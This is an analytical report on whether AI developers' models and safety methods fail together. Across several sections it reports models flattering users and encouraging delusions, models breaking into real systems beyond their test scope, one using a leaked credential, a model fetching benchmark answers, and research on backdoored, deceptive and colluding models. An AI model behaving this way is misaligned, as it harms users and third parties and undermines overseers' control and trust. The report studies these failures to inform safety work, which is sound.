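Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the baseline is too low. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. Any two answers to the same request will be far more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original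 study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the agreement.

The original study didn't include metaphors written by people. Comparing time to a river is a very old idea, and if most people would also do it when asked, the models may only be repeating their training text. Time is also an extreme example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, so at least some of the sameness is a shared default that users can change rather than an inability to answer differently.

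### What post-training adds

If post-training causes the resemblance, models should be more alike after it than before. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) compared the two stages, though with models that are now very old. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with help from GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, or with help from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those people wrote alone, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The text people contributed stayed as varied as when they wrote alone, so the loss of variety came mainly from the model's text.

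This suggests that post-training can narrow what one model writes, but different companies' models could still narrow towards different answers, with one settling on rivers and another on sculptors. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same requests to several developers' models before and after post-training, and check whether the models' answers become more similar across developers. The *Artificial Hivemind* comparison can't separate them, because its figures for different companies' models combine the effects of everything the companies did.

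In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each example. Reward models and AI judges matched these judgments less well when answers were of similar quality and people disagreed about them. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't easily show that some people love an answer and others hate it. If several developers train their models on scores like these, all of the models may serve minority tastes poorly.

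Models can also produce similar output without sharing a failure. It does no harm if they all describe time as a river, and ten models that all refuse to help a poisoner are behaving correctly. A shared failure can also appear in very different text. Two models might both encourage a user's delusion, one in a poem and the other in a list of practical steps, and still score as diverse on a measure of textual similarity. Studying shared failure therefore requires tests for particular faults.

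### The same faults at two developers

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, together with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of long simulated conversations, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

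Flattery was the most widely shared fault. Bowman and colleagues conclude that every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree, and o3 had occasional lapses. In one conversation, o3 accepted a simulated cancer patient's belief that her doctor was poisoning her, and it never expressed suitable doubt as the story grew into a conspiracy with multiple murders. The models' failures also tended to follow the same pattern. A model would first question an apparent delusion and suggest getting help, then become encouraging after the user had ignored this for a few turns. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which come from different companies.

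A shared method could plausibly explain the flattery, since training on human approval rewards agreement. But o3 flattered much less than GPT-4.1, even though both came from OpenAI. Both companies also reported progress soon after the tests. OpenAI (2025) says that its newer GPT-5 improved substantially on flattery, and Bowman and colleagues report moderate progress in Claude Opus 4.1. Even if feedback-based training makes flattery likely, developers can apparently reduce it without a different kind of training.

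Other faults varied more between models. When their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both more cautious. Each company therefore had both more and less cautious models. Similar capability doesn't explain this pattern well either, because o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

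All the models sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, for example by emailing journalists about a city that gave luxury hotels far more water per person than its slums during a drought. Bowman and colleagues found this only when the evidence of large-scale harm was very clear and the scenario made the option of reporting it obvious. The models may have behaved alike largely because their tasks were similar, with a simulated user who kept steering them towards dramatic action.

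The choice of tests can exaggerate how much the companies' models have in common. Anthropic designed one set of scenarios, about blackmail and leaked documents, around known faults in Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed at least some of the same faults. But tests designed this way are less likely to find faults that Claude doesn't have than faults that other models share with it. OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models help to correct for this.

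The exercise did not measure how often models fail in the same situation, because it gives only an average score for each model, as an audit of one employer at a time would. Two models with the same average may fail in different conversations. The simulated user also adapted to each model's replies, so no two models faced exactly the same conversation. The results therefore establish only that two developers' models had some of the same weaknesses in 2025.

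One way to avoid shared blind spots is for developers to run each other's tests. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can think of all the useful scenarios, and they want developers to release their test materials openly, which would give each company more tests. But if every company used the same released collection instead of its own, none of them would test for whatever the collection left out.

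### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask in advance which conditions would defeat which alignment techniques, whereas the cross-evaluation looked for faults that models already have. They are concerned with defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that no harm results if one fails. Stacking them adds little safety if the same conditions defeat them all.

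The analysis covers seven techniques. Two are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF). In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy its mistakes. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system is then trained to match their combined ability. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

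Against these, Dung and Mai set seven conditions under which a technique might not provide safety:

- The technique costs more, in money or performance, than developers are willing to pay. This cost is known as the safety tax.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in their development to pretend to share their developers' aims.
- AI systems that should check each other collude instead.
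- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging whether a task was done well is about as hard as doing it.
- Models carry the lessons of alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table shows their ratings, where "yes" means that the condition can defeat the technique.

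| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
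| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical ratings, and RLHF differs only in that it is safe from collusion, because its feedback comes from people. A developer that adds the other two to RLHF is still exposed to all five conditions that can defeat RLHF. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the methods' shared training process, in which a model gets most of its abilities from predicting text and feedback only shapes them afterwards.

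Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Representation engineering can cover four of debate's five weaknesses, and debate can cover early deception, one of representation engineering's two. Only bad generalization threatens both. According to the ratings, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weaknesses, even if both of Scientist AI's uncertain ratings turn out to be weaknesses. But nobody knows whether Scientist AI can be combined with current training, and Dung and Mai say this needs much more research.

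Dung and Mai's ratings are rougher than their table suggests, and their own text contradicts some of them. In the text, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, and they count extreme capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI. These contradictions affect their conclusions, because they call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising for having the fewest weaknesses. In the table, representation engineering has only two weaknesses, the same number as iterated amplification, which has four if we go by the text.

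The number of shared weaknesses is also a poor guide to how likely a joint failure is. Suppose two techniques share five weaknesses, each with an independent 1% chance of mattering, and two others share one weakness with a 20% chance. The first pair has about a 5% chance of facing a condition that can defeat both techniques, and the second pair has a 20% chance despite sharing fewer weaknesses. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain, and they don't estimate probabilities.

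Some experimental evidence supports the idea that alignment techniques that require few resources fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a fault in models that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and training on attacks could fail to remove the fault, even in combination. The experiment shows that these techniques can share a weakness, but because the researchers planted the fault themselves, it does not show how often such faults arise in ordinary training.

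Dung and Mai compare layers of protection inside one system, but their analysis also suggests why competing developers might choose the same layers. The cheap techniques have nearly the same weaknesses, and those with different weaknesses cost more. A developer that pays for an unusual technique risks falling behind its rivals. This resembles the hiring model in which each firm gains by adopting the shared ranking. Dung and Mai therefore think that publicly funded projects are better placed than private companies to pursue the expensive techniques. They also see value in keeping some alternatives in reserve in case a shared weakness becomes serious.

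Two developers that both use RLHF are exposed to the same failure conditions, but those conditions may arise at only one of them. For example, one company's models might learn to deceive early while another's might not. Bad generalization is the most worrying entry in the table because it threatens every technique except Scientist AI. It is the closest entry to the shared untested assumption, and switching between established techniques would not address it.

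### One evaluator behind several incidents

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The models had to find a piece of hidden information in simulated networks. The companies traced most of the cases to one supplier of tests, a firm called Irregular, though the disclosures look like the same alignment failure at four companies when read separately.

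Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was published first, on 30 July. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model reached real systems, belonging to three organisations. All six runs had used or interacted with Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

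On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a case involving the same misconfiguration at Irregular. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, the name of an invented target company happened to match the address of a real website, and models attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Meta disclosed a case involving its model Muse Spark 1.1 on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a news report quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026).

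On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue.

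Anthropic meanwhile found a fourth case of its own, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes:

| Incident | Models involved | Irregular's environment |
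|---|---|---|
| Four cases, disclosed in July and September | Anthropic | yes |
| Case disclosed on 4 August | OpenAI | yes |
| Case disclosed on 5 August | Meta | yes |
| Case confirmed in September | Google | yes, according to Irregular |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed on 21 July | OpenAI | no |
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July | OpenAI and Anthropic | no |

The phrase "the same issue" may overstate how much the Irregular cases had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios that shared only the unintended internet access. The open connection is therefore the common cause of all the cases, while the unlucky name has been shown to link only some of them. Both firms also have an interest in presenting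 the events as the result of a misconfigured test, which is less alarming than a model that ignores limits.

There are good reasons to agree with Anthropic that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models were told to break into a target and had false information about where they were. Irregular adds that the real website lacked common protections, so it was easy for most leading models to exploit. The same task, the same mistake in the set-up and similar capability are enough to explain why several companies' models did the same thing, without assuming that the companies shared an alignment technique.

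The models' training still made some difference. In Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected this early on but then convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents, which came from different scenarios. But they suggest that models affected by the same cause can differ in whether they stop.

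The failures were also rare, which helps explain why nobody noticed them for months. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular gives a rate of less than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January, but it found the first ones only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted a search. Both Anthropic and Irregular say better monitoring of the test records would have helped. Every client that relied on Irregular to isolate its tests was exposed while the flaw remained.

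Sharing a supplier also spread the warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If there had been four separate suppliers, finding a flaw at one would have been much weaker evidence of flaws at the others. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, which removes the danger but may make the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

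These incidents concern whether the testing was done safely, and they aren't evidence that Irregular wrongly judged any model to be safe. A more serious shared failure would be several developers releasing models with the same dangerous trait because the same evaluator missed it. That would also be harder to discover, since a wrong judgment doesn't leave evidence such as a hacked website.

### Going beyond the task without a hidden flaw

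The British case is a better test of whether different developers' models tend to exceed their authority, because the institute deliberately gave the models internet access. It told them which simulated networks they could attack and named some systems as off limits. Models still acted outside the test network without permission in 19 events. OpenAI says two of these involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

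So the same fault appeared at two developers without Irregular's misconfiguration. The models still shared a task, though, and their instructions didn't say what they could and couldn't do on the open internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. The institute had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. A shared training method that rewards finishing the task might also have contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the instructions in this incident. The split of 2 to 17 is weak evidence of which company's models are more careful unless one knows how many runs each had.

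In a case outside security testing, ComplexDiscovery reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, retrieved a benchmark's answers from the internet because the test allowed access to too many sites. This exploited the scoring, and the test was again loosely controlled.

To find out whether alignment techniques make models fail alike, an evaluator would have to give the same tests to models of similar ability but different training, with instructions that state the limits unambiguously. If models that share a technique exceed the limits in the same situations, and models with other training don't, the technique may well be the cause.

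In the British tests, a failure by one developer's model also gave another's an opportunity to fail, though the two failures had no common cause. An agent from the other lab had left an access credential exposed online, and GPT-5.6 Sol found and used it. Comparing the two companies' training methods, data and tests would not have predicted this link.

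## When correlated failures among AI developers raise the risk and when they lower it

Whether it is worse for AI developers to fail together or separately depends on how many of them have to fail to cause a disaster. One failure may be enough, even if other companies' models behave well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

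In other cases, a safe AI system might detect or contain an unsafe one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. If such defences always worked, a disaster could happen only if every developer failed.

The table shows the difference for five developers, each with a 10% chance of building a dangerously flawed model. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

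| Disaster if at least this many developers fail | Independent failures | 5% chance of a flaw common to all | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 41% | 27.5% | 10% |
| two | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10% |
| three | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| four | 0.05% | 5.0% | 10% |
| all five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, each developer still fails 10% of the time. There is a 5% chance that all five have the common flaw, and if they don't, each fails independently with a probability of about 5.3%.

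The expected number of failures is 0.5 in every column, but correlation concentrates them into fewer, larger events. If one failure is enough for a disaster, moving from independent to perfectly correlated failures cuts the risk from 41% to 10%. If all five developers have to fail, the same change raises the risk ten-thousandfold. Even a small chance of a common flaw accounts for most of the risk in the bottom rows, because five independent failures almost never coincide.

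### When a shared method is safer

A shared method may also be better or worse than the separate ones it replaces. Let p be the failure rate of each of n independent methods, and s the failure rate of a shared method that fails for everyone or for no one. The separate methods all work with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and all fail with probability pⁿ. The shared method is therefore safer if

s < 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when one failure is enough, and

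s < pⁿ when all must fail.

If five developers use separate methods that each fail independently 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.001%. So if one failure is enough to cause harm, a shared method that fails 30% of the time is safer than the five separate methods.

That conclusion is correct only if the shared method, when it fails, fails for every developer at once. Developers can use the same technique and still get different results, since their models, data and tasks differ. If five developers adopted the 30% method and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 83%. Making each developer more reliable is a much safer way to prevent single failures. Halving the individual rate to 5% lowers the chance of at least one failure to 23%, or less if the failures are correlated.

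Most real dangers probably lie between the two extremes, with sound systems containing some failures but not others. Let c be the chance that the sound systems contain the damage when some developers fail and others don't. With five independent developers, the risk of disaster is then

0.001% + 41% × (1 − c).

If all the developers' systems fail together, no sound system is left to help, and the risk stays at 10%. Independence is therefore safer only if c is above about 76%. This threshold is 50% with two developers and about 85% with ten, because each additional independent developer adds another chance of failure. Much of the disagreement about whether developers should share methods could depend on the size of c, which nobody has measured.

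Harm may also grow gradually with the number of failures. If every failure adds the same amount, correlation doesn't change the average harm. If harm grows with the square of the number, so that two failures are four times as bad as one, the average is 0.70 for independent failures, 1.55 with the common flaw and 2.5 for identical failures. Correlation raises the average harm when each further failure does more damage than the one before, for instance because it removes a defender or because misaligned systems help each other. It lowers the average harm when the first failure causes most of the damage.

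### Which hiring results apply to AI developers

The arithmetic of joint failures is the same for AI developers as for hiring firms, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem about worse hires doesn't apply to developers. In their model, the second firm loses by sharing a ranking because the first firm has already hired the best person. Developers can all use the same alignment technique, so a better one can lower every developer's failure rate.

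The strongest defence of monoculture in hiring relies on the number of jobs being fixed. That defence fails here too, because the number of safe models is not fixed, and anywhere from none to all five of the developers can succeed.

Competition also does less to push AI developers toward different alignment techniques. Hedden and Raghavan point out that drug companies would not all pursue the same compound even if they used the same algorithm to find promising ones, because only one company can patent it. An AI developer can keep using its alignment technique after a rival adopts it, so it has no similar reason to choose a different one.

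Individual and collective interests can still diverge. If a shared method fails 8% of the time and each developer's own method fails 10% of the time, each developer does better with the shared one, whatever the others do. When all five switch, the chance of at least one failure drops from 41% to 8%, but the chance that all five fail rises from 0.001% to 8%. Unlike the firms that share a ranking in the hiring model, the developers each get better results. But if a disaster requires all of them to fail, the loss falls on everyone who was relying on the others as a backup, and it doesn't appear in any developer's own failure rate.

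Hedden and Raghavan's result about exploration fits AI developers better than it fits employers. Their theorem in favour of separate groups assumes that anyone can choose any option, whatever the others do. This is true of published techniques but not of job candidates. Hedden and Raghavan say the theorem gives a strong reason to favour polyculture where the assumption holds.

Unlike the theorem's groups, which keep their results from each other until an observer collects them, AI developers publish some of their results as they go. If they all read the same papers and adopt whichever technique has the best record, they may abandon a good alternative after a few bad results. To prevent this, at least one developer has to keep using the alternative. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that anyone would accept an option that is probably worse to produce information for others.

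The theorem also assumes that every trial has a visible result. A diner knows at once whether the meal was good, but a developer may not find out that a model has learned to deceive. Developers also learn little from visible failures if they are rare. Suppose one technique produces a dangerous model once in 1,000 times and another does so five times in 1,000. After 20 models each, there is a 98% chance that the better technique has produced no dangerous models and a 90% chance that the worse one has produced none, so their records will usually be identical. Trying many techniques can therefore show which one best reduces common faults such as flattery, but it is unlikely to show which one best prevents a rare catastrophe.

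Trying out a technique on a powerful model can itself be dangerous. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, developers should explore as much as possible on weaker models, though the results may not hold for stronger ones.

### Combining safety methods in one system

In hiring, an ensemble can keep much of the information that separate algorithms provide. A developer can try something similar by applying several alignment techniques to one model. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one of them is enough to keep the system safe, the system fails one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, it fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as with the single technique.

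Combining different techniques within one system therefore helps even if one failed system is enough for a disaster, because the system fails only if every layer fails. Developers can also all use the same combination. If five developers use the same two techniques, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and a technique that fails for one developer fails for all of them, there is a 1% chance that all five systems fail, and otherwise none do. If each developer instead relied on a single method of its own with the same failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 41%. But five separate methods are safer if a disaster requires every developer to fail.

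Inside a system, a less reliable technique can be the better addition if its failures are less correlated with those of the existing layers. If the first layer fails 10% of the time, adding an independent layer that fails 20% of the time reduces joint failures to 2%. Adding a layer that fails only 10% of the time but has an error correlation of 0.5 with the first reduces them only to 5.5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail under the same conditions as existing techniques.

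Alignment techniques are harder to combine than hiring models. An ensemble can average the outputs of several hiring models without changing any of them, whereas alignment techniques often act on the same model and can interfere with each other. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are easy to combine but have nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai note that debate and iterated amplification, as their inventors describe them, assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Developers today mostly train for abilities and alignment one after the other.

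Representation engineering looks like the best candidate, since it requires few resources, works with current methods and has different weaknesses. But Dung and Mai warn that if developers use it in training, models may learn to deceive more effectively instead of becoming honest. The added layer would then also make deception harder for every other layer to detect.

The alternatives that Dung and Mai want to keep in reserve could matter if, for example, current training turns out to make AI systems resist shutdown. An unused alternative adds no failures of its own, but it helps only if the problem becomes visible in time and somebody has already developed the alternative far enough to switch to it.

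### Finding and repairing a common flaw

A flaw shared by several developers is more likely to be found because more people are looking for it. If five developers use the same flawed method and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing the flaw within a year, there is a 67% chance that at least one does. That developer can then tell the others, and one repair may work for all five. If each developer instead uses a different method with a different flaw, each flaw has only a 20% chance of being found, and on average four of the five remain undetected after a year.

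The advantage depends on developers telling each other what they find. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour and released six, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Amodei argues that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry. That is sensible if the cause is shared. If it isn't, the other developers may spend time repairing a fault they don't have, though the warning could still lead them to look for their own faults.

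The 67% figure also depends on the developers searching independently. If they all run the same tests and the tests can't detect the flaw, five searches are no better than one. Developers who use different methods can also find flaws by comparing their models. A flaw that one company's model lacks is easier to notice and evidently avoidable, whereas people may miss a flaw that every model has, or take it for a natural limit of the technology.

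Different tests help in a similar way. When OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that OpenAI found the Claude models respected the order of priority among their instructions but did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On scheming, the Claude models did especially well on some parts of the test and especially badly on others, so a developer that had run only one of those parts could have been misled.

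A failure must also be survivable for companies to learn from it. When models flatter users or break into systems during tests, companies get warnings they can act on. If a flaw first appears in a catastrophe, they get no such warning, and it doesn't matter how quickly a repair could have spread.

### Common practice or separate approaches

Amodei argues for spreading good practice across the industry through a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety techniques and others adopt them, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which puts pressure on its rivals. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. The evidence for this is his own account, and he runs Anthropic, which the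 account favours.

He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that companies should start voluntarily, because laws take time. If a single careless developer can cause a disaster, standards that improve the worst companies are very valuable, even if they make developers' failures somewhat more correlated.

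A rule requiring every developer to assess its models' risks lets each choose its own training methods. Amodei's outline for legislation consists mostly of rules like this, including requirements for risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the speed of development. These rules could still lead companies to use the same tests, but a rule requiring a particular alignment technique would be a much more direct common cause of correlated failures.

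In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that racing to the top doesn't achieve enough if the top is "woefully inadequate", as he thinks Anthropic's present practice is. Adopting the best available method makes a careless company safer, but it doesn't help with whatever that method fails to prevent. The race may also speed up AI development, since Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field.

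The clearest argument for keeping approaches distinct comes from Dung and Mai, who argue that techniques with the same weaknesses are poor backups for each other. If the failures of the available techniques turn out to be highly correlated, they think companies should develop and deploy dangerous systems more cautiously. But their argument is about layers of protection within a system. Applying it to separate developers also requires assuming that one developer's sound system can protect people from another's bad one.

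These positions are largely compatible. Every developer could adopt basic precautions, such as isolating its tests and disclosing incidents, while a few also develop alternatives to the usual training. The positions conflict when money or researchers are scarce and a company has to choose between copying a proven technique and working on one that might fail differently.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

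On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

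An independent evaluator should be free to displease the company it examines, and it should also make different mistakes from other evaluators. One that takes no money from anybody can still use the same inadequate tests as everyone else. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. That limitation affects all evaluators, however honest they are.

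The benefit of using several evaluators depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous trait in a model. If the company may release the model only when all three approve, the trait goes undetected 0.1% of the time. If the company needs only one approval, a model with the trait can be released 27% of the time. If the three evaluators had identical blind spots, it could be released 10% of the time under either rule.

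Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

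On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter about what independence requires. At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie their payment to the findings. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a December 2025 partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so it has trouble meeting the condition about other business.

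METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a better claim to financial independence, because it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics still question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team's six members can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

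OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which could reveal blind spots that rerunning the tests would miss. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

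In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain people, and no evaluator will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. thezvi still considers the four organisations good choices and the work valuable.

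The companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major cuts. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to publish, or its goodwill to get the next contract, has a reason to be lenient. Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators. Such a law would better protect their independence if it also prevented the companies from controlling their selection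 and funding.

Several developers may end up with the same evaluators. METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic saying that Accenture will work with other developers too. A shared evaluator can recognise the same flaw at two companies, but a flaw it misses may go unnoticed at both. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a few entities. Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, which would help if those evaluators use different methods.

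Trade secrets may limit sharing more than safety concerns do. One proposal in the talks Reuters describes would stop evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once. Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture from the METR team because evaluators may also work for other companies, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Such barriers could lead developers to use a wider range of evaluators, who might miss different things. They also make it harder for any one person to notice that two companies have the same problem, unless the evaluators can publish enough detail for others to make the connection.
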